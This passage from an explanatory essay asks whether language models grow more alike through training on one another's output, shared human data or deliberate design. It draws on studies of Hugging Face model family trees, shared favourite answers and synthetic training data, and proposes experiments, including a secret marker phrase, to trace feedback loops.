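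Some differences between related models also disappear quickly. When asked to name a cheese and a fruit, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" and "mango" every time, and its answers were less conventional overall than those of Claude Sonnet 5. In the next releases, Sonnet 5.5 was less conventional than Fable 5.1. Comparing only the first pair could have suggested that the two lines were separating.

### Family trees

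Openly released models are closer to the situation in the theory because many descend from one base model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. The researchers compared the models' descriptive data, such as licence, languages and task.

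In one study, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Independent random changes would have made the siblings less alike than parent and child. For example, if a random 10% of traits changed in each child, each would differ from the parent on 10% of traits, but the siblings would differ from each other on up to 19%. The siblings must therefore have tended to change in the same ways.

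Differences from the original model accumulated, with models less like their grandparents than their parents, and still less like their great-grandparents. But models in the same generation stayed relatively similar, so much of the change was in a common direction. Licences usually became more permissive, support for many languages gave way to support for English only, and documentation became shorter. The eight models that shared a pool of text in an earlier experiment also changed as a group.

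Some of the likeness between siblings probably comes from fine-tuning software, which seems to have added phrases such as "automatically generated" to the documentation of about 30% of derived models. The family trees record whose weights a developer started from, but not whether the new training data came from the parent's output, so they are not evidence about feedback. Two models with the same licence and language can also behave very differently.

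In Parikh's census, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict. Of the 93 models with relatives in the census, 56 had a relative as their closest match, compared with about 43 expected by chance. No single pair stood out clearly, because 96 one-word questions provide little information about any two models.

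The DeepSeek models V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. V3.2 also gave much more varied answers. When Parikh requested each model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, the difference between their scores shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. Most of the apparent separation therefore came from V3.2's more varied answers rather than from a split.

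### Where common favourites come from

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for shared favourites in base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave three base models the start of a helpful reply and let them complete a metaphor about time. Each model strongly favoured one image, and two favoured the same one. Llama 3.1 wrote about a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 wrote about a thief in 85% and 76%.

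The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples. Adding a single metaphor that used the model's existing favourite for a topic made that favourite appear in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. A single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and establishing an implausible metaphor took five to seven copies. If feedback works similarly, it should strengthen a model's existing favourites much more easily than it creates new ones, as the theory of iterated learning would also suggest.

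Parikh found the largest shift towards common answers in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a base model learns from example answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54%. Part of this increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When the base models Parikh tested ranked the most popular answers in each category, they already put the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

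Later training can make models more similar in content but more different in form. In two open training pipelines, Qiu and colleagues found that training on preferences reduced the distance between models in overall meaning from 0.25 to 0.17. Over the rest of training, the models' use of headings and their opening and closing phrases became more different.

These findings do not establish that human writing alone produced the favourites. Recent base models may have seen chatbot output during pretraining. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 saw more assistant-like text than the others, though they did not analyse the pretraining data. Word frequency does not fully explain the favourites either, because the models' favourite was the highest-frequency word among their answers in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories.

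### How much model output returns to training

Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data for turning base models into assistants was synthetic. In a set of two million examples, the other 2% would still be 40,000 human examples, far more than the drift model requires to keep copies together, so a high synthetic share does not necessarily mean that chance will quickly separate such models.

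According to Parikh, the developers of DeepSeek V3-0324 trained it on the outputs of a sibling model built for reasoning. This is one step in a possible feedback loop. A full loop would also require V3-0324's own outputs to help train a successor, and this case does not show that they did.

One model's use of the word "serendipity" suggests how model output might spread a habit. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose the word in 199 valid answers, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top choice, at 14%. The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. Some of these examples simulated a tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often. These examples may explain the habit, but Parikh did not test this by removing them and retraining the model. Later training reduced the word's share to 2%, so the pipeline did not keep amplifying it.

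Model output also enters training data through the web. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites research showing that machine translation produced a substantial part of multilingual web text. That research covers translations rather than chatbot answers, and the share in a training set could be very different because developers filter web text before using it. The paper also cites a sharp rise in words such as "delve" in medical abstracts after chatbots became widely available, and such text reaches a training set under a human author's name.

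Even data collected directly from people can contain model output. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human answers for comparison, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the submissions. A developer who buys new, supposedly human data in the same way might be adding another round of model output.

A loop between users and models would also require different kinds of people to choose different chatbots. Patel and colleagues cite figures that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, and that practical guidance and writing made up over half of its consumer messages. They also cite an estimate that nearly 20% of Claude messages fell into categories such as content creation and academic research. The categories differ, so these figures cannot be used to tell whether writers prefer one of the two. The same person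 may also use both. To measure this sorting, researchers would have to follow the same people across several chatbots, record their tasks and political views, and check whether they switched after an update. Even complete sorting would change the models only if each company trained on its own users' data.

### Feedback, shared data or design

Feedback, the choice of data and the choice of style could each explain much of this evidence. Models may be alike because they learn from one another's output, because their developers use much of the same human text, or because companies want a similar kind of helpful assistant. They may differ because each learns from its own users, because their data differ, or because each company chooses its own style. Headings and closing phrases separate models most clearly, but a company can easily choose them deliberately.

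Feedback and shared data are particularly easy to confuse. If two companies train on answers from a third company's model, their models may become more alike without a feedback loop, because those answers are just another source they share. To show that a loop exists, researchers would need records of which model wrote each training example and which later models were trained on it.

Developers could test how much similarity arises without feedback by training a model only on text from before chatbots existed, then fine-tuning it on answers written by people. If the model named "oak" as often as current models do, feedback would not be needed to explain that preference. If its answers were much more varied, researchers could replace some of the human answers with model output on the same topics and see whether the variety fell. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the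 effect grows.

To test for deliberate design, researchers would need companies' instructions to models and human raters, their scoring rules, and the dates when these changed. Some design choices affect behaviour without new training. Parikh tested 25 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. The average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. A company that switched reasoning on by default could therefore make its model suddenly seem to converge with others.

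Repeated surveys help detect feedback only if they cover successive versions of a model. Parikh questioned 41 of the same models again after about three months and found no change beyond random variation. The same result would be expected if the developers had not retrained the models, so it provides little evidence about feedback.

A company could trace a feedback loop directly by adding a harmless marker to its model's output. It would choose one of two equally good phrases at random, instruct its model to use that phrase more often, and keep the choice secret. If the phrase later became more common in competitors' models but the other phrase did not, the habit would probably have spread through the model's output. If the phrase also became more common in the company's own next model, which no longer had the instruction, that would be evidence of feedback.
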